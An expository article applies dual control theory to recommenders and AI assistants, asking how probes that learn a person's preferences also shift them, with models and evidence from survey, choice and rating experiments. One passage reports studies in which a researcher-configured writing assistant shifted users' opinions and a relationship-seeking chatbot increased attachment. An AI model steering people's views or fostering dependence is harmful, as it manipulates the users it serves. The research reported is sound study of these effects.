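# Learning a Person's Preferences Without Changing Them: The Dual-Control Problem for AI Assistants and Recommenders

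## Dual control, and what differs when the system is a person

Recommender systems choose which songs, videos or products to offer a person, and AI assistants answer requests and ask questions. Both have to learn what the person wants, and they do so largely by trying things and recording the response. Suppose a music service has no data on whether a listener likes jazz, so it plays her some. She skips most of it in the first week and much less in the third, and by the end of the month the service's estimate of her taste for jazz is high. That estimate is correct, but she may like jazz only because the service has been playing it to her for a month.

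A song is a probe if the service plays it at least partly to learn from her response, and a question or a suggestion can be a probe in the same way. Her preference state is the hidden number, or list of numbers, that represents what she currently wants. Displacement is the difference between her preference state after the probes and what it would have been without them. The same jazz songs that gave the service a good estimate of her preference state over the month may also have displaced it. Control theorists have studied actions that both reveal a system's state and change it since 1960, though mostly with machines in mind.

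### Feldbaum's problem

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems such as ships, paper machines and chemical plants. A controller, which may be a person or a program, chooses inputs (a rudder angle, a valve setting) that keep the state of the system near a target. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control for controllers that do not fully know the system they have to steer. A helmsman on an unfamiliar tanker, for example, has to hold the course while finding out how the ship responds to the rudder. He would learn a lot from a hard turn, but it would take the ship off course, and he learns little from the small corrections that hold the course.

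Feldbaum (1960) derived the general form of the optimal algorithm in *Dual control theory. II*, using dynamic programming. This method works backwards. It finds the best action at the last step for every situation that could arise there, then the best action at the step before, given that the last one will be optimal, and so on back to the present. Because the controller cannot see the state, a situation here is not a value of the state but a belief state, which is the controller's current probability distribution over whatever it does not know.

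That substitution makes the exact solution very hard to compute. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, pointed out that when the hidden state consists of three numbers, the belief is a probability distribution over three-dimensional space, and even storing a function of all such distributions is a major difficulty. He reported that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem this way. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, still described the optimal solution as easy to characterise but numerically demanding. According to *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019), exact solutions can be computed only for very small problems with discrete states and actions, because each minimisation is inside an expectation, which is itself inside another minimisation.

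The difficulty eases when a few numbers describe the belief completely. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief needs only a mean and a variance, or a covariance matrix when there are several unknowns. The exact theory of this simple case is still a research topic, sixty-six years after Feldbaum. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove that an optimal policy exists over an infinite horizon and that the standard algorithms converge to the optimal cost. However, they had to replace the Gaussian noise with discrete noise of the same mean and variance, and they leave open how far the two problems' solutions differ.

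### The dual effect and the separation principle

An input has a dual effect if it changes both the state of the system and the controller's future uncertainty about that state. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) gave this definition in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* and used it to divide controllers into two types. A passively adaptive controller learns from measurements as they arrive, while an actively adaptive one also considers, before it acts, what its action will let it learn later. A passive music service plays whatever its current estimate recommends, and anything it learns is incidental. An active one might play jazz tonight to find out whether the listener likes it, so that it can choose better next month.

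In some systems, an active controller has no advantage. In the standard textbook problem, the state changes linearly, the measurement is a fixed multiple of the state plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. The controller knows its own inputs, so it can subtract their effect from the measurements, and its remaining uncertainty is the same whatever inputs it chose. The separation principle holds here, so the controller can first estimate the state and then apply the rule that would be optimal if that estimate were exact. The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, which corrects the old estimate in proportion to the difference between each new measurement and its predicted value. Engineers like the principle because it splits one hard problem into two easy ones, and they often rely on it where nobody has proved that it holds.

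Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) claimed that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, acting as if the estimate were exact is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the inputs have no dual effect on the variance. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found an error in the proof and built a counterexample to the "only if" half. In their example, the input does change the later uncertainty, but the input that looks best without regard to learning is also the best one for learning. So the presence of a dual effect does not by itself prove that a controller should probe. The 1974 setting also assumes that inputs affect the measurements only through the state. This assumption fails when a recommender plays a song, because the listener responds directly to the song.

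A small example in Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, illustrates how much a controller can lose by ignoring the dual effect. The controller acts twice. It observes the state perfectly but does not know the gain b, which is how far one unit of input moves the state. In one version, the prior for b has mean zero and variance 0.5. A controller that treats the prior mean as exact applies no input at the first step, because it assumes inputs have no effect, and so it learns nothing about b. Its average cost was 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse searched over simulations with 10,000 runs each and found that the best first input was 1.67, which reduced the average cost to 17.60. In another version, treating the prior mean as exact led to an input of 2.53 when the best was 1.63. That input was too large because, when the gain is poorly known, a large input makes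 the next state hard to predict. Bar-Shalom and Tse call the tendency towards smaller inputs caution and the tendency towards informative ones probing.

### What changes with a person

In all of this engineering work, the goal is to move the state. The owner of the paper mill wants the paper to have a set thickness, and the controller's job is to bring it there. The drawback of probing is that the thickness is off while it lasts, but there is no objection to changing the paper in itself.

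The cost function stops making sense when the same mathematics is applied to the listener. A quadratic cost on the state penalises distance from a target, so a service that minimised it would push her taste towards a value somebody else had picked. The service should instead fit its choices to her taste and treat movement in that taste, which the engineer counted as success, as a possible cost. It is only a possible cost because people are often glad to have acquired a taste, and a listener who discovers jazz this way may be grateful to the service. The equations can measure how far her taste moved, but they include no term for whether she minds.

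The second difference, which would remain even if every displacement were welcome, is that the probe alters what it measures. Engineers know milder forms of this, since connecting a meter to a circuit can change the circuit's resistance. In the problem that Wang and colleagues study, the hidden quantity is fixed, so old and new measurements all concern the same number. The listener's response in week one, however, concerns her taste in that week. To use it in week four, the service has to know how much her taste has changed since then, including how much the service itself has changed it.

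It therefore faces two unknowns, what the person wants and how easily the person is influenced. These are hard to tell apart because both affect the same responses. A listener who warms to jazz over a month may have liked it mildly all along and been in a bad mood in the first week, or she may have been indifferent and highly suggestible. In the first case the service should play more jazz, and in the second it should perhaps stop and see what she chooses on her own. The gain b in Bar-Shalom and Tse's example corresponds to the second unknown, and their controller learns it by pushing the system and seeing how far it moves. Similarly, to learn from a listener's own responses how suggestible she is, a service has to risk changing what she likes.

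### A model with one number for the preference

Two equations are enough to put all of this into numbers:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = u(t) x(t) + v(t)

Here t counts steps of, say, one evening each. The preference state x(t) is the listener's taste for jazz at step t: positive if she likes it, negative if she dislikes it, and zero if she is indifferent. The probe u(t) is how much jazz, or how strongly jazzy a selection, the service chooses to play. Zero means no jazz, and a negative value means music at the opposite end of the scale. The response y(t) is what the service records, for instance a rating above or below neutral.

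The remaining symbols describe the person and the noise. Persistence, a, is the share of today's preference that carries over to tomorrow. The influence coefficient, b, is how far one unit of probe moves the preference state. Process noise, w(t), covers everything else that moves her taste, such as friends, films and moods. Measurement noise, v(t), covers everything that makes a response differ from her real taste, such as a phone call in the middle of a track.

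The second equation is a bilinear observation, a measurement proportional to the product of the probe and the hidden state. If the service plays no jazz, u is zero and the response is pure noise. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on systems of this type, gives this form as the simplest model of personalised recommendation, with y as the rating, u as the features of a film and x as those of the user. The observation and the dynamics together are a special case of the system analysed in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which proves that the separation principle fails for the general system. The general system has an additional term that lets the controller observe something even when it does nothing. A real service often has such a source of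 information, such as the listener's unprompted searches. The two equations above omit this term, so they sometimes make probing look more necessary than it is.

The first equation is cruder because it moves the listener's preference by the same amount whether she loves jazz or hates it. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), an item that a person likes draws their preference towards it, and an item they dislike pushes their preference away.

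Unless stated otherwise, a = 1, b = 0.1, the measurement noise has variance 1, the service's prior belief about x has variance 1, and there is no process noise. The service knows all of these values and is uncertain only about x. With a = 1, a displacement never fades, which is a strong assumption. The value of b is illustrative and not based on measurements of people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) also uses a step of 0.1 in a synthetic example of mere exposure, the tendency to like what one has met before, but that step multiplies a different function, so it is not evidence for the value used here.

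Suppose the service plays one probe of size 1, its prior mean for x is 0, and the listener's response is 0.8. The prior and the response each have variance 1, so the service averages them and estimates her taste at 0.4. The variance of the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5. This drop doesn't depend on her response, so the service can calculate in advance how much a probe will reduce its uncertainty. The song also shifts her taste by 0.1, so the service's estimate for the next evening is 0.5.

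That last step occurs only in systems that the probe changes. When the hidden quantity is fixed, a service with a consistent belief cannot expect its estimate to rise, because the possible increases and decreases balance on average. Here, the service can predict before it plays anything that its estimate will be 0.1 higher on average afterwards. A service that tracked only its estimates would record this increase as a discovery that the listener already liked jazz.

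One probe moves the listener by much less than the service's remaining uncertainty, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7. But after five probes of size 1, she has moved by 0.5, which is more than the remaining standard deviation of 0.41.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown. Here the unknown is the preference x, and the data are the response y, which has probability density p(y | x). The Fisher information about x is the average of the square of ∂ log p(y | x)/∂x, the rate at which the log-density changes with x. The information is low if a slightly different x would produce much the same responses.

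For y = ux + v with noise variance R, the derivative is u(y − ux)/R = uv/R. Its average square is u²/R, or u² when R = 1. The variance of any unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the Fisher information, so an unbiased estimate from one response to a probe of size 1 has a variance of at least 1. The 0.5 above is consistent with this bound because the service also used its prior. For Gaussian beliefs, precisions (inverse variances) add, so a precision of 1 from the prior and 1 from the probe gives a total of 2 and a variance of 1/2.

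| Size of one probe | Fisher information | Variance afterwards | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Information grows with the square of the probe's size, while displacement grows only in proportion to it, so larger probes yield more information per unit of displacement. This does not by itself justify large probes, because the two equations don't account for the possibility that a real listener given three times as much jazz may switch off.

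The table also assumes that the service knows b. Suppose it has only a rough estimate of how easily she is moved, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. A probe of size u then adds 0.01u² to the variance of her new preference. At size 1 this hardly matters, and the total variance is 0.51. At size 3 the total is 0.19, almost double the figure in the table. Beyond that size it rises again, because uncertainty about how far the song moved her grows faster than uncertainty about her earlier preference shrinks. The Fisher information about b is zero until she has answered a second probe, since her first response does not depend on b.

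## Experiments on whether asking and recommending change preferences

The examples so far use an assumed influence coefficient, b, of 0.1. To estimate b for real people, an experimenter would give probes to only a random half of a group and compare the two halves' preferences some time later. The difference is the displacement.

Experiments can't observe the preference state directly, so they record answers, such as ratings, or choices, such as which chocolate bar a person takes home. Either can change while the person's taste stays the same. A listener may rate a jazz album higher because the screen showed four stars next to it, or buy it because a survey reminded her that it existed, without liking jazz any more than before. To show that her preference changed, an experimenter would have to find the difference again later, without the stars or the survey.

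### Asking people what they intend to do

Evidence that asking people questions changes their behaviour goes back to at least 1980. In a study that year, described in Morwitz and Fitzsimons's *The Mere-Measurement Effect* (2004), Sherman asked people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable. They overestimated how likely they were to do it, but they later did it more often than people he had not asked.

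Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, tested the same idea on purchases. Asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. For cars, the purchase rate over the next six months rose by more than 35% in a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. This is a relative increase from a low base, since few people buy a car in any six months. But people with little intention of buying became less likely to buy the more often they were asked. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience of the product.

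Surveys also changed which brand people bought. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996), in *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior*, found that a general question about buying a car made current owners more likely to buy the brand they already had, and people without a car more likely to buy the most popular brands. The question named no brand, so it probably brought to mind opinions people already held rather than advertising a particular brand.

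Morwitz and Fitzsimons tested that explanation on 285 American students, using five Canadian chocolate bars that were not sold in the United States. The students read about the bars, rated them, and wrote a sentence or two about why they liked or disliked one of them, which made that opinion easier to recall. Some also answered a general question about how likely they would be to try a Canadian bar. At the end, each student picked a bar to take away. Students who had answered the general question were more likely than the others to choose a bar when they had an easily recalled positive opinion of it, and less likely when that opinion was negative. So the question seems to have strengthened the link between existing opinions and choices, possibly without changing the opinions themselves.

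In *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect*, Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir had 179 students rank five unfamiliar bars. They then asked some students whether they would try one of the bars, and others how positively they felt about having the bars available. Among students who chose soon afterwards, 76.4% of the first group and 56.8% of the second picked the bar they had ranked highest. Everyone was asked one question or the other, so the study does not show how asking compares with not asking. In a later study, participants who made two choices in a row picked their favourite less often the second time if they had been asked about their intentions, a drop that a lasting rise in liking would not easily explain.

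Asking people about their intentions also distorts the results when a service checks their answers against their later behavior. In an article for MarketingProfs, Chandon described three field studies covering customers of a French online grocer and American buyers of cars and computers. On average, the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% greater among people who had taken a survey than among similar people who had not. Suppose a music service asks listeners whether they plan to hear more jazz and then compares their answers with what they play. The answers will look more accurate than the same forecasts would have been for listeners who were never asked, because answering helped cause the listening.

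Two meta-analyses estimate the size of the effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with 54,985 people. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials on health with about 104,000 people. Both express the effect as the difference in behaviour between people who answered questions and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation of the behaviour.

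| Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Laboratory tests only | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Field tests only | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| 37 trials without a preregistered protocol | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
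| 6 trials with a preregistered protocol | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Publication bias means that studies that find an effect get published more often than studies that don't. Wood and colleagues found more small studies with large effects than they would expect without this bias, and corrected for it by adding 18 hypothetical missing results. Preregistration addresses a related problem by having researchers publish their plan in advance, so they cannot later choose the outcome that worked. The preregistered trials deserve the most weight, and they found no effect on average.

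These trials do not settle the question for recommenders, however. The largest, with 39,538 people, tested whether a questionnaire increased attendance at bowel cancer screening. Others concerned health checks, organ donation, alcohol and sexual health. A questionnaire is unlikely to remove someone's reasons for putting off a screening test, but people may have no reason to resist the influence of a question about music. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 over 21 tests of consumer behaviour, but they did not examine whether preregistration made a difference. When Miles and colleagues sorted trials by overall risk of bias instead, the half with the lower risk still had an average effect of 0.07.

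The newest meta-analysis, Long, Huberts and colleagues' *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (2025), finds more support for the effect. Across 13 interventions with patients, the outcome was 17% more frequent among those who had answered questions, with an interval from 4% to 30%. But the results varied a lot, and the meta-analysis leaves out the large trials of bowel screening and health checks, so it does little to offset their findings.

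The wording of a question and the type of behaviour it asks about may matter as well. In Wood and colleagues' data, asking people to predict what they would do had an average effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended to do had an effect of 0.12, with an interval that included zero. For risky or undesirable behaviour, the average effect was −0.05, also indistinguishable from zero.

These averages all measure behaviour, so they show at most that people's choices changed. Questions can also change how people describe themselves. According to *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, people who complete questionnaires about the consequences of an illness report more anxiety than people who do not.

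### Making people choose

An assistant can also learn by offering two options and recording which one the person takes. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate the products again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. For half a century, psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

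In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that the same pattern would appear even if choosing did not change preferences. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives more information about what the person already liked. Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a lamp the same rating, but her real liking for each differs from its rating by an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point. She takes the one she really likes more. On average, she likes it 0.56 points more than the other, so a second, equally honest pair of ratings will differ by 0.56 points on average. This gap appears without any change in her preferences because the experimenter sorted the products by her choice, which reflected a difference that the first ratings had missed.

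Experimenters can correct for the artefact by measuring how much spread appears without a choice between the two ratings. One group rates, chooses and rates again, while a control group rates twice and then chooses. The control group's choice comes too late to affect its ratings, so any spread in that group must be the artefact, and experimenters subtract it from the first group's spread. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined studies that avoid the artefact and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

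Another remedy is to use a choice that reveals nothing about existing tastes. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan led participants to believe that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nothing that could have guided their choice. Participants then learned which destination they had supposedly chosen, and rated it higher than before. The ratings did not rise when a computer chose. Since existing tastes could not have guided the participants' choices, the act of choosing must have raised the ratings.

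The change can also last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot and colleagues (2012) asked participants to rate holiday destinations before making hypothetical choices, immediately afterward, and again two and a half to three years later. The change in ratings persisted, but only for choices that participants had made themselves. This is the strongest evidence here that a probe caused a lasting change in preference, although the study measured ratings rather than holidays taken.

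### Showing a predicted rating

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item, then ask for their own rating. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) had users of the film site MovieLens re-rate films. Some saw their predicted rating raised or lowered by one star, and their new ratings shifted towards the displayed number. These users had already seen the films, so the display could not have changed their experience of watching them.

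In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed laboratory participants an artificially high or low predicted rating for a television programme before they watched it, then had them rate it immediately afterwards. Participants' ratings shifted towards the prediction, and in an experiment with jokes, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the error in the displayed rating. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system was unreliable, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information rather than simply repeating it.

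Random assignment rules out existing taste as the cause in both cases, because the same programme received a high number for some viewers and a low one for others. But the change was observed only in the answers viewers reported. If a viewer's liking is unchanged and only her rating is too high, the error belongs in the model's second equation, which describes responses, and b may be zero. A service that displays its own predictions would then be collecting partial copies of them and treating those copies as evidence that the predictions were right. Adomavicius and colleagues (2018) later found that random recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay for songs, so the effect extends to decisions involving money. A rating or bid made directly after the display cannot show how long the effect lasts.

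### Recommending the same kind of thing repeatedly

A recommender's influence would normally build up over many items. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looked for this build-up. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, observes a reward, and gradually favours the options with the highest rewards. Standard versions assume that each option's average reward is fixed. For a recommender, this means that a user's enjoyment of a genre does not depend on earlier recommendations.

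Liu and colleagues recruited paid online workers, who each read 50 comic strips and scored them from 1 to 9. The main comparison used two fixed orders. Forty people read five genres in rotation, and 38 read all ten strips of one genre before starting the next. Both groups saw the same strips, in the same order within each genre. If enjoyment of a genre were fixed, its average score should have been about the same in the two groups.

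It was not the same for three of the five genres. The rotating order scored higher in all five, and the largest difference was 0.57 points, for liberal political cartoons. When Liu and colleagues split the participants by how often they read comics, those who read them less than daily scored the rotating order higher, by 0.55 to 1.48 points depending on the genre, while daily readers scored the blocks higher, by 0.39 to 0.69 points.

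Part of this may come from which people were in each group. The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, nobody gave scores before the sequence began, and some people score everything generously. A few generous scorers in one group would shift the scores for all five genres in the same direction, as happened here. Liu and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling individual scores at each position, not whole participants, so the intervals understate this risk. Generous scoring would explain the gap among the daily readers, which stayed roughly constant during the session, but not the widening of the gap among the light readers.

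The design also can't detect an influence in which every strip permanently adds the same amount to a reader's liking for its genre, as in the model with a = 1. In either order, six earlier family strips have shifted the reader's liking by the time the seventh appears, so the average scores are equal. The averages can differ between orders only if something else happens, for instance if the influence fades between strips or if people tire of a genre and recover during a break. The light readers' results fit tiring and recovery. Fifty comics in one sitting is also more than most people would choose to read, and Liu and colleagues name boredom as a limitation.

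The experiment therefore showed a change in enjoyment during a session of less than 30 minutes. It had no later follow-up to test whether the readers' taste in comics had changed. One exploratory result hints at a different sort of preference change. In another group, which had picked its own genres throughout, 71.6% said afterwards that they preferred picking to receiving recommendations, compared with 50% to 68% across the groups without that choice.

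### Conversations with AI systems

A conversation mixes all of these probes, since an assistant may ask questions, offer alternatives and make suggestions within a few minutes. Many experiments on AI conversation test deliberate persuasion. They can show how far a system can sway people, but an assistant that asks questions to be useful is not trying to persuade.

Writing help is closer to how people ordinarily use AI assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side in its suggestions. In a survey directly afterwards, those who had used the assistant reported opinions closer to that side than people who wrote unaided did. The study doesn't show whether the effect lasted or whether a neutral assistant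 would also shift opinions.

Experiments from 2025 ran for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more tended to report more loneliness and more dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. And because everyone had a chatbot, the study cannot show how they would have changed without one.

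Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over a month, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing, but users' attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. Use does seem to have changed a preference here, but it was a preference for AI company, and the researchers had designed the chatbot to produce attachment. These experiments provide no estimate of how much an assistant would shift a person's preferences by asking neutral questions about films or holidays.

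### Discovering a taste and acquiring one

A listener discovers a taste for jazz if she would have liked it had she tried it at any earlier time. She acquires the taste if hearing jazz made her like it. Only acquisition counts as displacement, because it changes her preference state, whereas discovery changes what she and the service know about that state. A single listener's record can look the same in both cases.

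An experiment can separate discovering a taste for jazz from acquiring one by giving all listeners enough jazz to find out whether they like it, then randomly varying how much they hear next. A listener who has only discovered an existing taste should end up liking jazz just as much whichever sequence she hears. If listeners who hear more jazz in the second stage like it more at the end, and still do after a break, they have acquired some of that liking. Comparing listeners who heard jazz with listeners who didn't is not enough, because if people tend to underestimate jazz before they try it, both discovery and acquisition would leave the first group liking it more.

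The comics experiment comes close to this design because both groups read the same strips, but it lacked a set of new strips for everyone to score at the end or, better, a week later. Blind choice also separates revealing a preference from changing it, because the choice carries no information about existing taste. The control group that rates twice before choosing can separate them too, but only on average, not for any one person.

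Most research on intention questions cannot show whether they change people's preferences or help people discover them, because it records purchases or attendance, not liking. Morwitz and Fitzsimons's results suggest that the questions make existing opinions easier to recall, which is closer to discovery. Wood and colleagues found only faint support for that mechanism across the literature. Their index of how easily attitudes came to mind was related to the size of the effect, but it explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies.

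Some people may need thirty hours of jazz before they can hear what is good in it. No experimental design can determine whether those hours revealed a taste or built one, because the answer depends on what it means to have had the taste beforehand.

### What the evidence implies for b and a

Treating each average effect of asking as the displacement from one probe of size 1 gives values of b from about −0.02 in the preregistered health trials to 0.38 in the laboratory tests. The assumed value of 0.1 lies in that range, but this is weak support for it. The averages are effects on behaviour, measured relative to how much behaviour varies between people, and nobody has established how many units of u a survey question corresponds to. If questions mainly bring existing opinions to mind, b for asking could be zero even where asking changes what people buy.

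The term b u does not depend on what a person already likes, and this form fits the evidence worse than the term's size does. The question about Canadian chocolate moved people towards bars they liked and away from bars they disliked, and repeated surveys discouraged people who were already reluctant to buy. A question has no direction of its own, so its effect must depend on the preference state. The sign of b may differ between light and heavy comic readers. An average near zero could therefore hide substantial influence on individuals, and a controller that treated the average as exact would ignore that influence, as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's example.

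There is less evidence on how long these effects last. In Wood and colleagues' data, studies with longer delays between question and behaviour found smaller effects. Their regression implies that effects were about 0.17 smaller in studies that waited a month than in studies that measured behaviour on the same day. But this compares different studies of different behaviours, so it does not show how an effect fades within a person. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2004), in *The Short- and Long-Term Effects of Measuring Intent to Repurchase*, followed customers over time and found that the increase in repeat purchases decayed quickly. Wood and colleagues also cite effects up to 12 months after questioning, and the holiday ratings had not returned to their old values after two and a half years. Persistence probably differs between kinds of probe, and none of these studies provides a value of a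 for any of them.

A single follow-up cannot determine both a and b. Suppose an experiment finds a displacement of 0.1 thirty evenings after one probe of size 1. If a = 1, then b = 0.1 and the change is permanent. If a = 0.977, which halves a displacement every thirty evenings, then b is about 0.2 and most of the change will be gone in a few months. Measuring again after another thirty evenings would distinguish the two cases, since the displacement would be 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second. But asking people about their preferences at each measurement may change those preferences, so the experimenter would do better to measure a separate random group at each delay.

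## Models of how recommendations move preferences

To account for its influence on a listener, a service needs a model of how each recommendation changes her preferences. Theorists have proposed several kinds of model, which differ on whether a recommendation's effect depends on existing tastes and whether it fades. Many recommenders use none of these models and treat preferences as fixed.

### The error from treating preferences as fixed

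Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, point out that some of the most popular methods make this assumption. Matrix factorisation, for example, uses a few known ratings to fill in the rest of a table. It assumes that each user has one true, unchanging rating for each item.

Suppose a service makes the same assumption about the jazz listener in the scalar model, where a = 1 and b = 0.1. It plays her 20 probes of size 1 and averages her responses to estimate her taste. Each song raises her taste by 0.1, so her first response reflects her starting taste and her twentieth reflects a taste 1.9 higher. Over the 20 responses, the increase averages 0.95, so the estimate is on average 0.95 above her starting taste. Each response has a noise variance of 1, so the service reports a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22, which is less than a quarter of that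 bias.

The estimate is also wrong about her present taste. After the twentieth song, her taste is 2.0 above where it started, so the estimate is 1.05 too low. It matches her taste about halfway through the songs.

With n probes, the average error is b(n − 1)/2, which grows with n, while the reported standard error is 1/√n, which shrinks.

| Probes | Average error about the starting taste | Reported standard error | Error in standard errors |
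|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 3.95 | 0.11 | 35 |

More data makes the service more confident in the wrong answer because averaging removes only errors that vary from one response to the next. A phone call lowers one response and a good mood raises another, and over many evenings these effects cancel. The shift in the person's preferences raises every later response, so averaging doesn't remove it and the standard error doesn't include it.

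The service could notice that her responses rise over the 20 evenings. But they would also rise if her friends had been talking about jazz all month, so the service could not tell from the trend alone whether the songs caused the rise.

In this model, the service can alternate probes of +1 and −1 and reverse the sign of her responses to the negative ones. This reduces the average error from 0.95 to 0.05 and leaves the standard error unchanged. Each probe undoes the displacement from the one before because opposite probes move her by equal and opposite amounts, which is not true in every model.

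### Linear movement

The scalar model has a version for many tastes at once. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, study the system

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = u(t)ᵀ C x(t) + v(t)

The input u(t) is now a list of an item's features, and the changing preference state x(t) is a list of tastes. The service still observes only one number, the response y(t). The matrices A and B replace a and b, and C determines how much each taste contributes to the response to each feature.

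With these matrices, a probe can change tastes that it does not measure. Suppose one unit of jazz raises the listener's taste for jazz by 0.1 and her taste for blues by 0.05, and her response to jazz depends only on her taste for jazz. After a month of jazz, the service has thirty responses that measure her taste for jazz and none that measure her taste for blues, but it has raised both.

Sattar and colleagues assume that the system is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the influence of a recommendation fades. If each taste keeps 90% of its value from one evening to the next, a displacement of 0.1 shrinks to 0.035 after ten evenings. Even a unit of jazz every evening would raise her taste by no more than 1, however long this continued, because at that level she loses 0.1 each evening and gains 0.1 from the song. With a = 1, her taste would keep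 rising without limit.

Stability is an odd assumption for a model of a person, because it makes the tastes she arrived with fade at the same rate. After fifty evenings only 0.5% of her original liking for jazz would be left, and without recommendations she would drift towards indifference to everything. Sattar and colleagues set the starting state to zero. This makes little difference, since the starting state fades anyway, but it means that, apart from noise, the responses reflect only the effects of earlier probes. A more realistic model would give each listener a level to which her tastes return, but adding that level to x as a constant component would break the stability assumption.

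### Biased assimilation

Under biased assimilation, unlike in the linear model, a recommended item shifts a person's preferences towards it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it. Researchers first used the idea to explain how opinions polarise, and *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* applies it to recommenders.

The preference state is a direction, p, represented by a list of numbers scaled to length 1. Each item is also a direction, q, of length 1. The service observes the person's rating, p·q, possibly with noise. This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item that leaves the person indifferent, and −1 for the exact opposite of what the person likes. After each item, the preference becomes

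p + η (p·q) q

scaled back to length 1. The number η is the step size, which sets how easily the person is influenced.

Suppose the listener's preference is at 30 degrees to the first axis, the service plays an item that lies along that axis, and η = 0.1. Her preference is p = (0.866, 0.5), the item is q = (1, 0), and her rating is 0.866. The update adds 0.1 × 0.866 to the first coordinate, giving (0.953, 0.5). Scaling this back to length 1 gives (0.885, 0.465), which is at 27.7 degrees to the axis. Her next rating of the same item would be 0.885.

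If the service instead plays the opposite item, −q, her rating changes sign, but her preference moves exactly as before because the two minus signs in (p·(−q))(−q) cancel. She dislikes −q, so she moves away from it and towards q. Alternating between opposite items therefore does not reduce the displacement here, although it did in the linear model.

If the service keeps playing the same item, the tangent of the angle is divided by 1 + η with each play. (The formula printed in the paper's proposition for constant η has half this rate, but its proof gives the rate used here.) After 20 plays, the listener who started at 30 degrees is at 4.9 degrees. Someone who started with a slight dislike of the item moves towards −q instead. Preferences still converge if η shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as it might if people became harder to influence with experience.

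An item exactly at right angles to her preference doesn't move it. Her rating of that item can still be informative, because a small turn in her preference changes her rating of a neutral item more than her rating of one she loves. But the service would already need to know her preference to choose such an item.

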